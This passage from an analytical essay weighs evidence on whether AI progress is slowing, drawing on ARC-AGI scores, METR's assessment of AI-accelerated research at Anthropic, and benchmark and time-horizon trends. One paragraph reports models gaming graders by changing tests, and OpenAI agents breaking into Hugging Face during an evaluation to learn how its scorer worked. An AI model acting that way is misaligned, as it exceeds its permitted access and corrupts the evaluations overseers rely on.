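| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software | 54% |
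| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's settings | 99.9% |

The early results are some of the best evidence for premise 3. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), developers scaled up pretrained models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed at around 34%. Models without reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Scores rose when researchers changed the method. Contest entrants used test-time training, in which a system briefly trains on a task's own examples before it answers, and OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length.

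The ARC Prize Foundation often reports that humans can solve 100% of its tasks, meaning that each task was solved by at least some of the people tested. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) required at least two people to solve each task, but the human panel's average score was 60%, according to eWeek. A model that scored 54% was therefore already close to the average participant.

High scores on the first two tests don't prove that a model learns new tasks efficiently, because developers can train it on vast numbers of similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* reports one sign of such training. Models receive the tasks as grids of numbers, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC-AGI uses, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. In Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a model with only 75 million parameters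 solved roughly 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks after about four hours of dedicated training on one chip. It managed about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so what it had learned carried over only partly.

### ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's two scores

The third version replaces the single puzzle with a small game. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and gets no instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

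For each completed level, the score depends on the number of actions:

S = (h/a)²

Here h is the number of actions a fairly efficient person needed, and a is the number the AI took. The ratio h/a is capped at 1.15. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels have more weight, so finishing only the first of five levels earns at most 6.7% for the game. The launch scores of 0.1% to 0.5% therefore mean that frontier models made almost no progress or took far more actions than the person did.

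Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that passes each screen to the model and carries out its chosen action. The standard harness, used for every company's models, carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write down. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, and condenses the record when it gets long.

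Keeping that record mattered more than extra reasoning. With OpenAI's features, Astra scored 96.7% even on its lowest reasoning setting, 34 points above its best result on the standard harness. The better runs also cost less, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

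The lower score, 62.7%, is the right one for comparing companies' models, and the rise from Sol's 7.8% is still very large. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage mixed the two kinds of score by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The 99.9% is more informative about what language models can do with a working memory. The features behind it are available to any developer who uses OpenAI's models and contain no strategies for these games, unlike a harness written for particular games. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

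Astra's efficiency was the bigger surprise. Using OpenAI's features, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI on this kind of efficiency. But Astra cost far more than people did. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, whereas the foundation paid people roughly $13 per game they tried, plus a small bonus for finishing. The action count also excludes any practice a model had in training. Developers could have trained on many generated games of the same kind, as they may have done with the earlier tests. The foundation made this harder by keeping the scored games secret and deliberately unlike the public ones.

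ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not claim that it is AGI. The games are small and predictable and have definite goals, whereas real work often has none of these features. Mike Knoop, another co-founder, wrote that there isn't yet enough evidence to call Astra AGI, and the foundation had warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. But *ARC-AGI-3* had argued only months earlier that the latest reasoning models showed "limited ability to cover novel domains". Astra's result counts strongly against that claim for games of this kind, but is weaker evidence about learning over months, which the test does not measure.

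### When is a modified system still "the current approach"?

Developers' general reply to the critics is that their method keeps changing. Many frontier models now use a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many subnetworks, so a model can have far more parameters without a matching rise in computation. Developers added trained reasoning in 2024. They also let models search the web, run code, store notes between sessions, and work inside agent software that plans and checks long tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best of these additions will end up inside the models. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a way of prompting existing models and later became part of o1.

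Researchers are also trying designs that differ more from current language models. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, which is based on LeCun's design, on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple pick-and-place movements in laboratories that were not in its training data. Other groups build language models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing one token after another. None of these designs has replaced the transformer in the most capable models, but a developer could adopt one without starting from scratch.

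Whether the current approach can reach AGI depends on what counts as the current approach. If it means a larger pretrained model that answers without reasoning, the critics were largely right, as the flat ARC-AGI-1 scores show, but developers no longer rely on that method alone. If it means a pretrained model combined with reinforcement learning, tools and memory, the critics' case has become much weaker since 2024, though continual learning and physical work remain open problems. Few of the critics would extend the claim to every neural network trained on data, since that would include LeCun's own proposal.

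When a model solves a problem by writing code, both sides can claim the result. In one ARC Prize experiment, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a maze solver, added programs for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. Marcus could reasonably call these programs the symbolic component he has long said is necessary, and OpenAI could just as reasonably call them a tool its language model has learned to use. Apple's researchers excluded tools, on the grounds that a student who integrates with software hasn't shown that they understand integration. Excluding tools makes sense for studying how a model reasons, but it matters less for predicting what AI systems will be able to do, because people will use them with tools.

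Some direct evidence also supports combining neural networks with symbolic programs. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with NVARC's neural system, the program scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, more than NVARC's winning score of 24% in 2025. The paper is self-published, and frontier language models had already done better by late 2025, so the result shows that the combination can help but not that AGI needs it.

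The claim is testable only if a critic says in advance which ability is missing, how to measure it, and which additions would count as a new method. Chollet came closest to doing this, and the scores then rose much faster than his foundation expected. Developers should meet the same standard, because the claim that scaling is enough can't be tested if they describe every successful new idea as more scaling.

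### The AAAI survey

The same ambiguity affects the survey that sceptics cite most. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research (AAAI 2025). The report included a survey of 475 people, 76% of whom thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

TechSpot paraphrased this as adding more computing power and data to current models, which is narrower than the original wording. Someone could have agreed with the statement because they doubted neural networks altogether, or because they thought AGI was close but would require reasoning training or better memory. The 76% figure combines both groups, and it measures doubts about a method, not beliefs about when AGI will arrive or whether progress will slow.

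Van der Weij reports that 67% of respondents worked in academia and 19% in companies, and The Decoder adds that 53% were in North America. Academics have less at stake in the success of AI companies, but they also see less of their unpublished work. The people who chose to answer may also differ from AI researchers as a whole.

The survey's biggest limitation by late 2026 is probably its age. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models had only just appeared. ARC-AGI-2 came out the same month as the report, and reasoning systems still scored in single digits on it. The panel's 24 researchers named long-term planning, continual learning, structured memory of past events, causal reasoning and contact with the physical world as weaknesses. A new survey would be more useful if it asked about each of these separately and described the system respondents should have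 in mind, including its tools and memory.

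## Whether AI-assisted research can prevent a slowdown

Better AI systems can help people find better ways to train the next ones. If this feedback loop is strong enough, it could make up for slower growth in text, chips and money, and premise 3 of the stall argument would be false. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultra-intelligent machine" could design even better machines, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues recall in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. People now call this recursive self-improvement. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that AI was already speeding up its research and that, given enough computing power, the trend pointed to a system that could design its own successor, though this had not happened yet and was not inevitable. AI could prevent a stall without being able to design its own successor.

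### Faster research against harder problems

Researchers in any field use up the easy ideas first, and AI-assisted research has to overcome this to prevent a slowdown. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because the industry kept adding people. An AI developer could instead add AI systems that do research, which get better as its software does.

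A simple model shows when that is enough. Let A be the level of software, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation, and let R be all the research effort so far:

A ∝ R^r

Here r is the number of times A doubles when R doubles once. Suppose that AI does the research, so that the effort put in each month rises in proportion to A. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the developer supplies effort twice as fast. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of:

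2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 0.7 each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, and at r = 1.2 it takes about 11% less time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 19.7 |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Taken literally, the last row implies infinitely many doublings within 55 months, so some limit not included in the model would have to prevent that.

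With r below 1, the loop can't sustain the pace of progress by itself, but it can amplify growth from other sources. If the developer increases other research inputs at a steady rate, software eventually improves 1/(1 − r) times as fast as it would without the loop, or about 3.3 times as fast at r = 0.7. A fairly weak loop could therefore offset much of a slowdown, as long as the other inputs keep growing.

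Outsiders have trouble estimating r because developers improved their software while using far more computation. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the past gains in efficiency depended on this growth in computation, so crediting them all to research would make r look too high. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but thinks the error is small, because he guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and their computation doesn't grow much in that time. He made up his figures for illustration and asks the companies to publish the real ones.

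### When experiments run short of chips

Researchers test ideas about training by training models, which takes chips. The effect of extra AI researchers therefore depends on how well their labour can substitute for experiments, the question behind *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose that AI multiplies research labour L by ten while the computation for experiments, C, stays the same. A common economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function, gives the two inputs equal weight as follows:

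research output = L^0.5 × C^0.5

Output then rises about 3.2-fold. But if labour is a poorer substitute for experiments, output might follow the harmonic mean of L and C. It would then rise only 1.8-fold, and extra labour could never more than double it.

A limit like that would break the loop, because once extra labour adds almost nothing, research effort stays flat while the problems keep getting harder. Even at r = 1.2, each doubling of A would then take 78% longer than the last.

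Thomas Kwa of METR estimates that computation is growing threefold a year, which he calculates would by itself increase research input about 1.6-fold a year. But AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a lasting shortage would limit both experiments and the AI labour meant to replace them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, explores how AI could speed up its own development through what METR (2026) describes as a series of simple models, so it is better suited to showing which assumptions matter than to predicting a date.

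### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on how strong the loop is comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data, and METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to extracts on the blog thezvi, they saw test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training computation, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

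METR measured progress mainly with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had gained about as much in one year as in the previous two. An earlier estimate, published with the model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

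METR estimates a doubling overall, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's team did not fully agree. When METR tried other statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks or left out particular models, nearly every version still gave a figure of around two. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

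Ord reads the same scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and a bigger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord gets a speed-up of only about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR did not rely mainly on these scores, which are just the public part of its evidence. METR does say that the hidden evidence made it more confident. Shlegeris's reply is reasonable, but readers who accept it have to trust METR on the point in dispute.

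Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. METR also warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, Infobae reports, which would make ordinary growth afterwards look like acceleration. For the question of a stall, this is probably a bigger weakness in the evidence than Ord's objection, because a company that is catching up with its rivals can double its own pace while the best systems in the world improve no faster than before.

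METR also looked for anything likely to stop progress over the next 12 months. It found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computation for training or experiments, but its view changed several times as it got more information, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report before it was published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

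Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has roughly doubled the pace of the company's progress. In its public report in August, the company put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2". METR judged that this report understated the acceleration, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its share listing that it has crossed the threshold.

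### Was AI the cause?

METR very tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the gain in pace. If the pace has doubled, that means AI raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

METR is confident that training computation did not start to grow faster. A hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have set off the acceleration, but in Rodriguez's account METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. There is less public evidence for AI's role. The acceleration began at about the time that Claude could first write code unsupervised for hours. Researchers said colleagues had found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. By August, Anthropic counted Claude as doing about a quarter of its research work from start to finish under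 human supervision, compared with almost none early in the year. This fits METR's conclusion, but much else changes in a year at a fast-growing company, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

Some critics think the explanation is spending on computing. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee, points out that computation matters for more than training. AI systems that write code, design experiments and generate training data all use inference compute, which every leading developer has increased enormously since METR's baseline period. The post also cites Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, who observed that Anthropic's spending on computing seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

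This is consistent with METR's finding, because a developer can use AI to speed up its research while spending heavily on the chips the AI runs on. But if the faster pace depends on ever more inference, AI-assisted research is partly a new way to turn chips into progress, and a chip shortage would weaken it. METR found only that training computation had not begun to grow faster. It was still growing, so the finding doesn't show how Anthropic would do if that growth stopped.

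*Iron Makes Iron* calls what METR found "weak recursion", in which a technology helps produce better versions of itself, as iron tools improved ironmaking. "Strong recursion" would mean an AI that plans and builds its successor on its own, and the post finds almost no evidence of that. In interviews, staff told METR that AI mainly assists people and does not yet make the most important contributions alone, which supports this reading. Weak recursion could still be enough to prevent a slowdown.

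### Why a twelvefold gain for staff is not a twelvefold gain for the company

In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The company was moving only twice as fast, which might seem odd if these estimates were accurate.

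Kwa's analysis explains most of the gap. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. He then uses an estimate that gives labour a weight of 0.55 in research progress and computation 0.45. The last row of the table adds training computation. It uses a range for software's share of progress implied by Ajeya Cotra's calculations; Cotra also works at METR.

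| What speeds up | Assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | Anthropic's count | 8 |
| A researcher's total output | Coding was half the job | 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 |
| Progress in algorithms | Labour has a weight of 0.55 | 2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8 |
| Capability of new models | Software brings half to two-thirds of gains | about 1.4 to 1.5 |

An eightfold increase in code thus makes the company about 1.5 times as fast. The gain shrinks at each step because AI has not sped up every part of the work. Kwa stresses that the analysis is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

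Even the eightfold figure may overstate the gain. AI tends to write longer code for the same job, and people now ask for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for monitoring an experiment. Kwa adds that coding with AI can be more fun, so researchers may do more of it than their work requires. He still thinks the average Anthropic researcher's output has probably more than doubled.

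Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction, from overall progress to labour. She estimates that if overall progress has doubled, algorithmic progress must have sped up two- to threefold. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to perhaps tenfold, which she finds surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported.

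The match is weaker support than it looks, because METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Employees answered them with little effort, and people are poor judges of their own speed. METR showed this in a 2025 trial, summarized in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed or forbidden at random. They believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker, so the slowdown is little evidence of how the tools of late 2026 affect speed. Programmers' tendency to misjudge their own speed is more likely to persist. Kwa notes that METR could not easily repeat the trial later because developers had become so unwilling to work without AI.

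The wording of the question also makes a large difference. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticised the sample size and framing of the company's staff survey, and concluded that the results were little evidence about risk.

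The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the same gap appears in whole fields. He argues that individual scientists have been getting more productive for decades while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He worries that AI could make this worse, because researchers who all consult the same few models may pursue similar ideas. He concedes that it is probably too early to tell whether this will affect AI companies.

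### Is the loop strong enough?

The most specific sceptical estimate comes from Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), published less than six weeks before METR's report. Naam calculated that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone produce runaway growth. He argues that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and he cites OpenAI's record on real research tasks as a sign that the loop is weak. He still expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology.

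Naam's estimate can be compared with METR's by converting both to values of r. In the simple model the loop sustains itself at r = 1, so Naam's estimate corresponds to an r of 0.1 to 0.2 for the loop as it now works, which would make progress only 11% to 25% faster. METR's best guess, that AI raised Anthropic's pace by a factor of about 1.8, corresponds to an r of about 0.44. The two estimates agree only near the bottom of METR's range. The comparison is crude, because the model describes growth after it has settled down and METR had only a year of data. But METR had scores for unreleased models that Naam could not see, so his estimate is probably too low for Anthropic. His main conclusion still holds, because 0.44 is well below 1.

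The loop could get stronger, however, as AI takes over more of the research. Today people still choose the problems and judge the results, so better software raises research effort less than in the worked example, where AI did everything. Cotra expects AI's share of the work to grow, and she warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, and people to keep the essential work between tasks, which is hard to specify. Human speed would then still limit the whole process. METR's finding that models designed no useful new evaluations fits his view, but it describes the models of 2026, and such weaknesses have sometimes disappeared within a year.

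METR looked for bottlenecks only up to late 2027. In the OpenAI projections that Whitfill and colleagues used, growth in computation starts to slow in about 2028. AI-assisted research would then have to make up for slower growth in the chips it runs on.

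## What the measurements of capability show

On the broadest measures of AI capability, the best models' scores are rising faster than they were a year or two ago, which suggests that progress is not yet slowing. But every measure has faults, and some of these faults can make steady progress look like a slowdown, or hide a real slowdown.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023

The ECI draws on many benchmarks, so it is a good place to look for a slowdown. Epoch AI gives these scores for leading models, and the last column is calculated from the release dates.

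| Model | Released | ECI | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | about 9.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | about 11.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | about 16 |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI used data up to December 2025 to estimate that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024. That was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. A newer estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. On OpenAI's own version of the index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These figures are too close together to establish a further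 acceleration, but none suggests a slowdown.

The break in the trend came a few months before OpenAI announced o1. Reasoning training is a plausible cause of the faster pace that followed, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. It is less clear whether the pace rose again in 2026. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate. The case for a second acceleration depends on METR's heavily redacted findings about Anthropic's unreleased models.

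Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. To say how fast something improves, we need a scale whose steps are all the same size, like degrees Celsius, and no measure of AI capability has one. Going from a one-hour to a two-hour time horizon is one doubling, and so is going from 10 hours to 20, but the second adds ten times as many hours. Neither doublings nor hours show how much better the model is.

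The objection weakens both the claim that progress is 90% faster and, equally, any claim that progress has slowed by some percentage. It is less useful for defending the claim that gains have nearly stopped. To test for a plateau, we only need to know whether new models are better than old ones, and a scale can rank models correctly even if its steps are unequal.

### How quickly models used up the hard tests

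FrontierMath's problems can take expert mathematicians hours or days. During 2025, the best models went from solving about 10% of them to about 25%, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025). Over the same months, the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%.

Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose nearly as fast, from under 1% to 62.7% in six months on the standard harness.

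The two Tier 4 scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can explain only a little of the rise. If errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% overall would have solved about 9% of the sound ones, which is still far below 97.6%.

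Flawed test problems can also make progress appear to stall when it hasn't. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had test cases that reject correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so scores might level off at around 84% even if models fixed every bug correctly.

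One commenter in a LessWrong thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), had already taken those scores as a sign that progress was behind the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*. He pointed out that the top SWE-bench score was about 75%, while the scenario had projected 85% by the end of that month. On the audit's figures, even a perfect programmer might have struggled to reach 85%. But the audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, so the benchmark could understate or overstate their ability.

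Cheating can also raise scores. When a program marks the work, a model can sometimes pass by interfering with the marking, for instance by changing the tests its code has to pass. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. A high score from such a run would be a very poor measure of how well the agents can do the intended task.

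### Time horizons and their revisions

METR's time horizons also show faster progress. The table gives 50% horizons, the first five from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) and the one for Mythos from METR's tracker.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
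| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Estimates of the more recent doubling time range from 89 days, in METR's January 2026 figures for the period since 2024, to about four months, which is eightfold growth a year.

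The ECI gives similar results. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, a gain of eight points a year would mean a doubling every seven and a half months, and a gain of 15 points would mean a doubling every four months. The rule comes from the models that METR tested, so the two measures are not fully independent.

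METR has revised its horizon estimates quite a lot. It first gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, with 25 minutes at 80% success, as tdo recorded at the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a new version of its test suite, *Time Horizon 1.1*, and raised GPT-5's horizon to 3 hours 34 minutes. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR attributed the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. In March it corrected its statistical method, which cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

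The estimated growth rate is much more robust than the estimates of the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for errors in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizon estimates by 28% to 47%.

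It makes sense that the growth rate is the more reliable result, because doubling every human time would also double every horizon and leave the ratio between any two models unchanged. An error that was proportionally larger for longer tasks would distort the growth rate. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, who would finish sooner than typical ones. METR would then have underestimated how long those tasks usually take, and so understated the growth. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

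The newest values are especially uncertain because the suite has too few long tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model mostly completes and others that it mostly fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the suite gave little evidence of where its ability ended, and METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded in April 2026 that the latest apparent acceleration might be a statistical accident. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable on that suite.

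Critics also object to what the horizon measures. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that 50% success is a low bar and that nobody has published the curve at 95% or 99%. In the simple form of METR's curve, with b set to 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 95% horizon of about two hours and a 99% horizon of 24 minutes. These values extrapolate well beyond what METR has tested, but they show how much the horizon shrinks when a job requires higher reliability.

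Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer can score them all, none involves working with or competing against others, and few penalize mistakes or limit resources. He also thinks METR timed too few people and drew too many of them from its own circles. These are good reasons not to assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do most 12-hour jobs, but weaker reasons to think progress is slowing. Witkin accepts that 80% horizons have grown at a similar rate to 50% ones. Unrealistic tasks would hide a slowdown only if models were improving on tidy tasks while improving less and less on messy ones.

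### METR's update of 20 November 2026

In METR's next update, Kinniment and colleagues addressed part of this criticism by adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

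If the working week is a 50% horizon, like METR's headline figures, it is close to the earlier trend. A horizon of 12 hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach about 46 hours seven months later, when Astra came out. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's capability index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available. The acceleration that Lee doubted in April therefore looks more likely to be real than it did then.

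Most of the human times in the new suite are still estimates, presumably because a single human attempt at a week-long task takes a week. METR has found tasks hard enough for the latest models, but it knows less precisely how long those tasks take people. If the estimates are double the true times, Astra's horizon is about 20 hours instead of 40, a difference of less than four months of progress at the current pace.

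Models did worse on the tasks that need judgement. They designed no evaluations that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models improved even on these tasks. METR rated the evaluations designed by Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", Newsroom America reports, while a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". A model could improve that much and still not produce anything METR wanted to use. There are also too few tasks of this kind to estimate a growth rate from the change between the two years. METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain hard to establish, because work that is difficult to verify is also difficult to score. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied the weaknesses of AI evaluations, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them.

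There is good evidence that models are improving quickly at work a program can check, but little evidence about how fast they are improving at other work. A slowdown only in work that needs judgement could therefore go unnoticed for some time.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

Companies can avoid some of these problems by recording how often AI succeeds at jobs their own employees give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does this for the company's coding agents, which write and run programs on their own. It estimates how often the agents succeed at tasks that would take a person a given amount of time.

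| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rate doubled on the shorter tasks in seven months and rose even faster on the longer ones. It also varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

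OpenAI warns that part of the change may have come from employees giving agents different work as the models improved, iXBT reports. The figures understate the improvement if employees gave agents harder jobs, and overstate it if they learned to pass on only the jobs that agents do well. Agents were also doing far more work, with the daily total per researcher rising from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays.

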